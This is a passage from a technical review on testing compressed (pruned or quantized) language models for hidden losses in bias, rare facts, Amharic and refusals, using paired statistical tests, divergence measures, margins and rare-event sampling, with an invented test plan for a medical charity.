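Mistral at 50% sparsity is the most worrying case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, which few developers would notice, but its stereotyped answers rose by 84%. On questions about age, 61.7% of its answers were stereotyped. Random guessing can't explain this, since it would give 33% across all three options, or 50% if the model never chose "unknown". The other two models' stereotyped answers hardly changed at this sparsity, although their perplexity rose much more, so perplexity didn't predict bias.

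Rath and Maliakkal report large increases in bias for all three models at 70% sparsity, but much of this looks like a breakdown. These heavily pruned models lost the ability to identify questions that had no answer. Gemma chose each of the three options about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When the original Mistral named a person, it chose the stereotyped one about 71% of the time, and this fell to 55% after 70% pruning. Its total number of stereotyped answers still rose, because it chose "unknown" only 26.5% of the time, down from 60.5%.

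The same problem affects the finding that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at 70% sparsity. Rath and Maliakkal asked each question five times and counted it as biased if any answer was stereotyped. A model that guessed independently each time would give at least one such answer to 87% of the questions. They compare their figure with the 21% in Hua and colleagues' work and call pruning the greater risk, but this compares extreme pruning with ordinary quantization, and the two studies define change differently.

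### Subgroup shifts and small samples

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* covers stereotypes about men, women and particular occupations. Quantizing Llama to 3 bits raised its preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women, so the total barely moved. Removing 15% of the layers raised the preference by about 7 points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women, and these shifts also mostly cancelled out in the total.

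Wu and colleagues also searched for the subgroup with the largest shift in each model:

| Model and compression | Subgroup | Change for the subgroup (95% interval) | Change in the total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SparseGPT, 2 of every 4 weights removed | Secretaries | −53.1 points (−77.7 to −14.1) | −2.2 (−9.1 to +4.2) |
| Qwen, 10% of layers removed | People with Down's syndrome | +37.5 points (−17.3 to +74.4) | −1.2 (−2.1 to −0.2) |

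These figures are much less certain than they look. The interval for Down's syndrome includes zero, so the data are consistent with no change or a fall. The interval for secretaries excludes zero, but it spans more than 60 points and describes the most extreme of many subgroups. Even if compression had no real effect, the largest of many noisy estimates would usually look large. Showing a lasting change in how the model treats secretaries would require a new set of questions about that occupation, large enough to narrow the interval.

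## How to check rare behaviour after compression

The most useful way to test a compressed model is to give it and the original the same questions and compare their answers one by one. This reveals changes that don't show up in a total score, such as the bias flips in quantized chat models. It also makes a small loss easier to tell from chance, which matters most for groups with few test questions.

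### Answers that flip in both directions

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed measuring the effect of compression by counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. They quantized several chat models in six ways and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

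Almost as many answers improve as get worse because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. This largely offsets the odds on a four-option test, where changing a right answer always makes it wrong but changing a wrong one has only about one chance in three of making it right. In Llama 2 70B, the average gap between the two most likely options on MMLU was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

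At those rates, on an invented test of 1,000 questions where the original model gets 600 right, compression would turn 30 right answers into wrong ones. It would also change 53 of the 400 wrong answers, and about 18 of those would become right if the new choice were random. So 48 answers would flip between right and wrong, but accuracy would fall only from 60% to 58.8%. Dutta and colleagues note that a changed wrong answer usually has better than random odds of being right, which brings the number of answers gained even closer to the number lost.

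Is a drop of 1.2 points real? Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, answer this with a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let $b$ be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If compression did no harm overall, each flip was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of seeing at least $b$ losses is then

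$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}$$

With $b=30$ and $c=18$, $p$ is 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold. A developer who treated the two scores as coming from separate tests would get a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference instead of 0.7, and would dismiss the drop as noise. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3% on large benchmarks.

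A flip rate means little without a baseline, because some flips have nothing to do with compression. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware or with the other requests in the same batch. As Kübler and colleagues point out, the same model can therefore give different answers even when it always picks the most likely token. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) measured a baseline using the mildest compression, which stores the weights in 8 bits. It changed 5.0% of a small Qwen model's answers to 8,398 multiple-choice questions but left accuracy almost the same (49.5%, compared with 49.6%).

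### Changes in probability

An answer can become less secure without flipping. To measure this, researchers run both models on the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token at each position. At a single position, let $p_v$ be the original's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the compressed model's. The KL divergence and the total variation there are

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \lvert p_v - q_v\rvert$$

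Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Researchers average each measure over all positions in a text. Neither requires a known right answer, so both work on any text.

Suppose the original gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Compressed model's probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.023 | Unchanged |
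| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.090 | Changed |

Moving twice as much probability doubles the total variation but roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The chance that the top token changes also grows roughly in proportion to the amount moved, so total variation should predict it better.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested this on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed versions of 19 models. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a range of 0.89 to 1.29 in 95% of versions. The share also grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant linking them varied about fourfold between models and texts.

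The constant varies because the KL divergence is averaged before the square root is taken. At a single position, total variation was typically about half the square root of the KL divergence. If an average KL of 0.01 is spread evenly across positions, total variation is about 0.05 and roughly 5% of top tokens change. If the same average comes from a KL of 1 at 1% of positions and no change elsewhere, total variation averages about 0.005 and only about 0.5% of top tokens change. Maths problems are closer to the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and most of the divergence is at a few positions.

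This matters when someone compares figures from different reports. In pairs of versions measured on different models and texts, the version with the lower KL had more changed tokens 11% of the time. The version with the lower total variation had more changed tokens 1% of the time. When both versions were measured on the same model and text, the figure for KL was only 0.2%.

KL divergence is also easy to miscalculate when the two models are very similar. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a programming library, understated the average divergence by 19.0% and 4.4% for two 8-bit models. The function can even return exactly zero when it works in 16-bit numbers. Calculating the divergence directly from the models' raw scores largely avoids the problem.

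### Distance is not quality

None of these measures shows whether a change was for the better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two questions. If $V$ answers out of $N$ flip and a share $f$ of those flips are improvements, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

In the invented test, $V$ is 48 and $f$ is 18/48, which gives the drop of 1.2 points. The score doesn't change if $f$ is one half, however large $V$ is.

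They tested 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of the coding model Devstral. Across all versions, a higher KL divergence went with a lower average benchmark score (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. For these versions, KL still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55), but not clearly with the share of flips that were improvements.

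The first result is partly circular because the researchers defined "closest to the original" by a KL threshold below which they found no significant correlation. But they got nearly the same answer when they instead used all versions that kept at least 99% of the original score. Each comparison included only 16 to 22 versions, so the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. KL divergence is useful for rejecting badly damaged models, but there is little evidence that it can pick the best of several good ones.

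Felicio gives a more extreme example. On maths problems, magnitude pruning and Wanda produced the same KL divergence in a small Gemma model and changed nearly the same share of its top tokens. But magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

### Damage concentrated in a few inputs

An average divergence also doesn't show where the damage is. Suppose 0.5% of the tokens in a test text are in Amharic, and compression causes a KL divergence of 2 on those tokens and 0.01 on all the others.

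| Summary of the same text | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.01 |
| 99th percentile | 0.01 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2 |
| Mean for English | 0.01 |
| Mean for Amharic | 2 |

The mean is only 0.02, and the 99th percentile also misses the damage because the affected tokens make up less than 1% of the text. A percentile can reveal damage to a rare group only if the fraction of tokens above it is smaller than the group's share of the text. Even then, ordinary tokens that the model is uncertain about will also have high values in real text.

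Separate results for each group are much clearer, but someone has to know which groups to look for. High percentiles of divergence don't require such a list, and a developer can read the passages with the largest divergence to find out what they have in common. Hooker and colleagues' pruning identified exemplars are a similar tool for images, and they also don't need labels to pick out cases for people to inspect.

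Nikolić and colleagues found that the 99th percentile of KL divergence was no better than the mean at ranking the compressed versions closest to the original. But they judged the rankings against average benchmark scores, which would barely change if a rare behaviour were damaged, so high percentiles may still be useful for finding such damage.

### Answers with a safe margin

Some answers are certain to survive quantization. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, work from a simple condition. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the original model's two highest scores for an input, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which quantization changes any score. At worst, the leader falls by $\varepsilon$ and its rival rises by $\varepsilon$, so the top answer can't change if

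$$z_1 - z_2 > 2\varepsilon$$

Compression cannot change which answer scores highest if that answer's lead is more than twice the largest error in any score. If the scores are 5.0 and 4.2, errors of up to 0.3 cannot reverse their order, but errors of up to 0.5 could, by changing the scores to 4.5 and 4.7. Many answers with smaller leads will still stay on top, because the errors seldom combine in the worst possible way. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) derives the same condition for language models that choose between listed options.

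How often the condition holds depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues used the same kinds of model to classify inputs and to search, that is, to rank stored images or documents by their similarity to a query. They then rounded the models' weights to 4 bits.

| Model | Classifications changed | Top search results changed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
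| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text) | 4.3% | 33.4% |

In the researchers' tests, quantization changed 14% to 46% of top search results in models that kept their accuracy as classifiers. They attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to score the right class above every other class, which produces a wide gap between the scores. A search model learns to score the right document above a sample of others, so its training doesn't create a wide gap between the best and second-best matches in a large collection. About 86% of the classification inputs met the safety condition, compared with 3.5% of the search queries.

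The average quality score hid many changes in individual search results. In text search with 4-bit weights, the usual score fell by 2.7% to 7.6%. But among queries where the original model ranked a relevant document first, the quantized model moved that document out of first place 16% to 22% of the time. Some of the replacements were also relevant, so not every change made the results worse.

A developer who runs only the compressed model doesn't know $\varepsilon$ for a new input. Zhou and colleagues therefore run both models on a sample of unlabelled inputs and measure how far quantization shifts the winner relative to its rivals. They set a threshold that this shift exceeds on only a small share of the sample, such as 10%. The developer then trusts an answer only if its lead in the compressed model is at least the threshold. For new inputs of the same kind, the chance that an answer is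 both trusted and changed is at most about 10%. The check accepted 85% of image classifications, and 1.5% of those accepted had changed. It accepted only 11% of text searches.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it does little to protect a rare group. If 1% of requests are in Amharic, the check could pass a changed answer for every one of them, and the total would still be far below 10%. Each group that matters needs its own sample and threshold.

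In classification, inputs can be sent to the original model when the compressed model's top answer has only a small lead over the second. When Zhou and colleagues did this for the 25% of inputs with the smallest leads, they recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy lost to quantization. They estimate that this takes 47% of the compute needed to run the original on everything. The original still has to be in memory somewhere, which defeats the purpose of compression on a phone unless the phone can call a server. The method doesn't suit search, where nearly every query has a small lead.

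Margins can also show where to test before compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on a small model that chooses between options, suggests calculating the original model's margins on a sample of real traffic and counting the inputs that are close to a tie. A kind of request with far more near-ties than the rest needs more test questions. The method is best for mild compression, because in the paper's tests the original margin predicted the compressed model's margin almost perfectly at 8 bits but explained only 39% of the variation at 3 bits.

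### Forecasting which abilities will fail

Wang and Bagci found that different kinds of damage remove the same short-answer abilities first, which makes it possible to forecast losses. They measured each task's fragility, $n$, by randomly damaging a model without compressing it. To predict the effect of a particular compression method, they then needed only the strength of its damage, $h$, which they estimated by testing the compressed model on three multiple-choice benchmarks and a word-copying task.

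Suppose the four tasks give a strength of 0.2. A task with a fragility of 1 should then keep $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%, of its chance-corrected score, and a task with a fragility of 3 should keep $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%. If the second task is a four-option test on which the original model scored 70%, the forecast is $25 + 0.55 \times 45$, or about 50%.

Wang and Bagci made such forecasts for the other 12 tasks. The median error was 0.11 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the compression method. Assuming that every task loses the same share of its score gave errors of 0.20 to 0.21. They had hoped for an error below 0.10, but two runs of the same random damage also differed by about 0.12, so there was little room for improvement. Fragilities taken from other families of models worked almost as well (0.12 to 0.13), which would let a developer skip damaging the model.

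The same approach worked for single facts. Facts that survived random damage more often were more likely to survive compression, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. This measure predicted survival better than the frequency of the answer did.

An error of 0.11 is large compared with what most 4-bit models lose. The forecasts also covered only compressed models that had already lost at least a tenth of their typical score. When models kept 85% or more of their ability, the fragilities still roughly predicted the order of the losses, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. A forecast can therefore suggest which tests to run first but can't replace them. It also doesn't extend to long answers, which didn't follow the shared order.

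Checking a compressed model for losses still requires questions with known answers. Wang and Bagci also looked for warning signs that work without them, but none reliably predicted losses in a model they hadn't used to fit the prediction, and the best explained 38% of the variation. Khan and T tested whether disagreement between an 8-bit model and a more heavily quantized copy reveals which answers are wrong. It was no better than the 8-bit model's own uncertainty, with scores of 0.684 and 0.682 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

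### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $r$ that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never occurs in 3,000 trials, its rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, the behaviour would occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day.

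Detecting a change in a rare rate takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the 5% level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\big]}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

trials. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, this is about 47,000. Even then, the original would show the behaviour only about 47 times and the compressed model about 24 times.

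Most rare behaviours need far fewer trials than this, because only the situations that call for them are rare. Few users write in Amharic, for example, but a tester can write 1,000 questions in Amharic. If compression lowers the share of right answers from 80% to 70%, the same formula gives 290 trials per model. The huge samples are necessary only when the model itself rarely produces the behaviour, such as a warning that it adds to one answer in 1,000.

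Asking both models the same questions reduces the number further. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a classical formula for this. If a share $\rho$ of the answers flip, a test with $m$ questions has at least an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy of

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\rho/m}$$

If compression flips 10% of answers, a test with 100 questions can detect changes in accuracy as small as 8.9 points, and one with 500 questions can detect changes as small as 4.0 points. A benchmark with 20 questions about a rare disease can therefore detect only a very large drop in accuracy.

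Zhuang and colleagues compared four models before and after 4-bit quantization, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest change was 3.2 points, which is too small to detect reliably if 10% of answers flip. They couldn't check how many answers flipped because they hadn't saved the individual answers. They recommend reporting both $b$ and $c$, which takes no extra testing. They also found that rewording the prompt changed scores by 2 to 10 points, so the original and quantized versions of a model must get the same wording.

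### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer samples

Tests often take only the most likely answer to each question, which reveals almost nothing about a model's rare outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 dangerous requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always picked the most likely token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each.

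They reduce the number of samples with a standard statistical method, importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the original model to show a rare behaviour, they sample from a related model that shows it more often, then correct for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $x$, let $q(x)$ be the related model's probability of writing it, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With $k$ samples from the related model, the estimated rate is

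$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original shows a behaviour once in 10,000 answers and the related model once in ten. Out of 500 samples from the related model, about 50 will show it. If each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely in the original, each counts as 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably produce no examples.

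The weights vary, and an estimate that depends on a few very large ones is unreliable. The related model must also give some probability to every relevant answer that the original can produce. If it can't produce some of them, as might happen if the program discards unlikely tokens, the estimate will tend to be too low. On benchmarks of harmful and misleading answers, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

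They didn't test compressed models, but the method should apply to them. A tester who could read the probabilities of both the original model and the compressed copy could even use the same samples for both, weighting them separately for each. This would show whether compression had made a rare behaviour more or less likely.

Importance sampling estimates how often a behaviour occurs in response to a given prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt will cause one, and need to see only the model's answers. They break a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. If $F$ is the rare event and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are milder versions of it, then

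$$P(F) = P(F_1)\; P(F_2 \mid F_1)\; P(F \mid F_2)$$

One test estimated how often Qwen3-14B gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. About 10% of random prompts led to answers of at least 440 tokens. The researchers made small changes to those prompts and kept only the versions whose answers were still at least that long. About 10% of this second group led to answers of at least 645 tokens. In a third group, built the same way, 33% led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the three percentages gives an estimated rate of 0.33%. Across all the tests, each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 answers. The average results agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where the researchers checked.

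The estimated rates apply to random 40-token prompts that no user would type, and changing how the prompts were generated altered some estimates a hundredfold. The researchers therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in use. This could be enough for checking compression, since the original and compressed models can be tested on the same distribution of prompts. The method also needs a behaviour that varies by degree, such as giving answers that are too long. A model either names the right capital or doesn't, so that behaviour has no obvious milder forms.

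### A test plan for a 4-bit model

Suppose a medical charity wants to replace its 16-bit chat model with a 4-bit version. Most users ask about common conditions in English. A few ask about rare diseases, write in Amharic or make dangerous requests that the model should refuse. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Before compressing the model, the charity divides its test into these four groups and collects 1,000 items for each. It classifies a fact as common or rare by how often the answer appears in a large collection of text, not by how popular the question's subject is, because the two measures can give different results. With 1,000 items per group and four separate tests, it can expect to detect a drop of about 3 points in a group where 10% of answers flip, or 4 to 5 points where 20% do.

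The charity keeps these test items and close paraphrases of them out of the calibration text. Otherwise the compression program could preserve the model's behaviour on those particular inputs, and the scores would overstate how well it handles other inputs of the same kind.

Both models get the same prompts, on the same software, and always choose the most likely token. A fact counts as right only if the model gets it right in two different wordings, which removes many lucky guesses. Questions about both groups of facts use the same short-answer format, so the charity can compare the results directly. The Amharic test has four options per question, so its scores need a correction for guessing. People read a sample of the replies to dangerous requests, because a program that looks for refusal phrases would count nonsense as compliance.

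Finally, the charity runs the original model again with a different batch size. The share of known items that the model gets wrong on this second run is the noise baseline.

| | Common facts | Rare facts | Amharic reading | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before compression | 800 | 300 | 500 | 900 |
| Right before, wrong after | 40 | 60 | 75 | 20 |
| Wrong before, right after | 30 | 25 | 45 | 15 |
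| Right after compression | 790 | 265 | 470 | 895 |
| Known-item loss | 5% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Known-item loss in the noise baseline | 1% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| McNemar test ($p$) | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

With four tests, a cautious threshold for each is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The p-values for the losses on rare facts and Amharic are well below it. Noise explains some, but not most, of the known-item loss on rare facts, which exceeds the baseline by 15 points, compared with 4 for common facts. For Amharic, retention is 94%, but correcting for guessing lowers it to $(470-250)/(500-250)$, or 88%.

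The refusal score fell by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 1.7, so the result doesn't prove that refusals are intact. Whether a possible loss of 1.7 points is acceptable depends on how much harm one extra dangerous answer could do. The test also doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which might now be more common and would need a separate group of test requests to check.

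An overall score would have hidden both clear losses. If common questions make up 97% of real requests and the other groups 1% each, accuracy weighted by use falls by 1.04 points, almost the same as the 1.0-point fall for common facts alone.

The four groups can't reveal damage to a behaviour that nobody listed. To look for such damage, the charity runs both models on several thousand real requests, with private details removed, and sorts the requests by total variation. Staff read the few hundred requests at the top and look for a shared topic, language or type of task. If they find one, they write a new group of test items for it.

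The charity might then add Amharic text and material on rare diseases to the calibration set and compress the model again, or use more bits. Either way, it should test the new version on items it hasn't used before. It chose the remedy because of the first results, and any new version would probably answer some of the 135 items lost in the two weak groups correctly again by chance.
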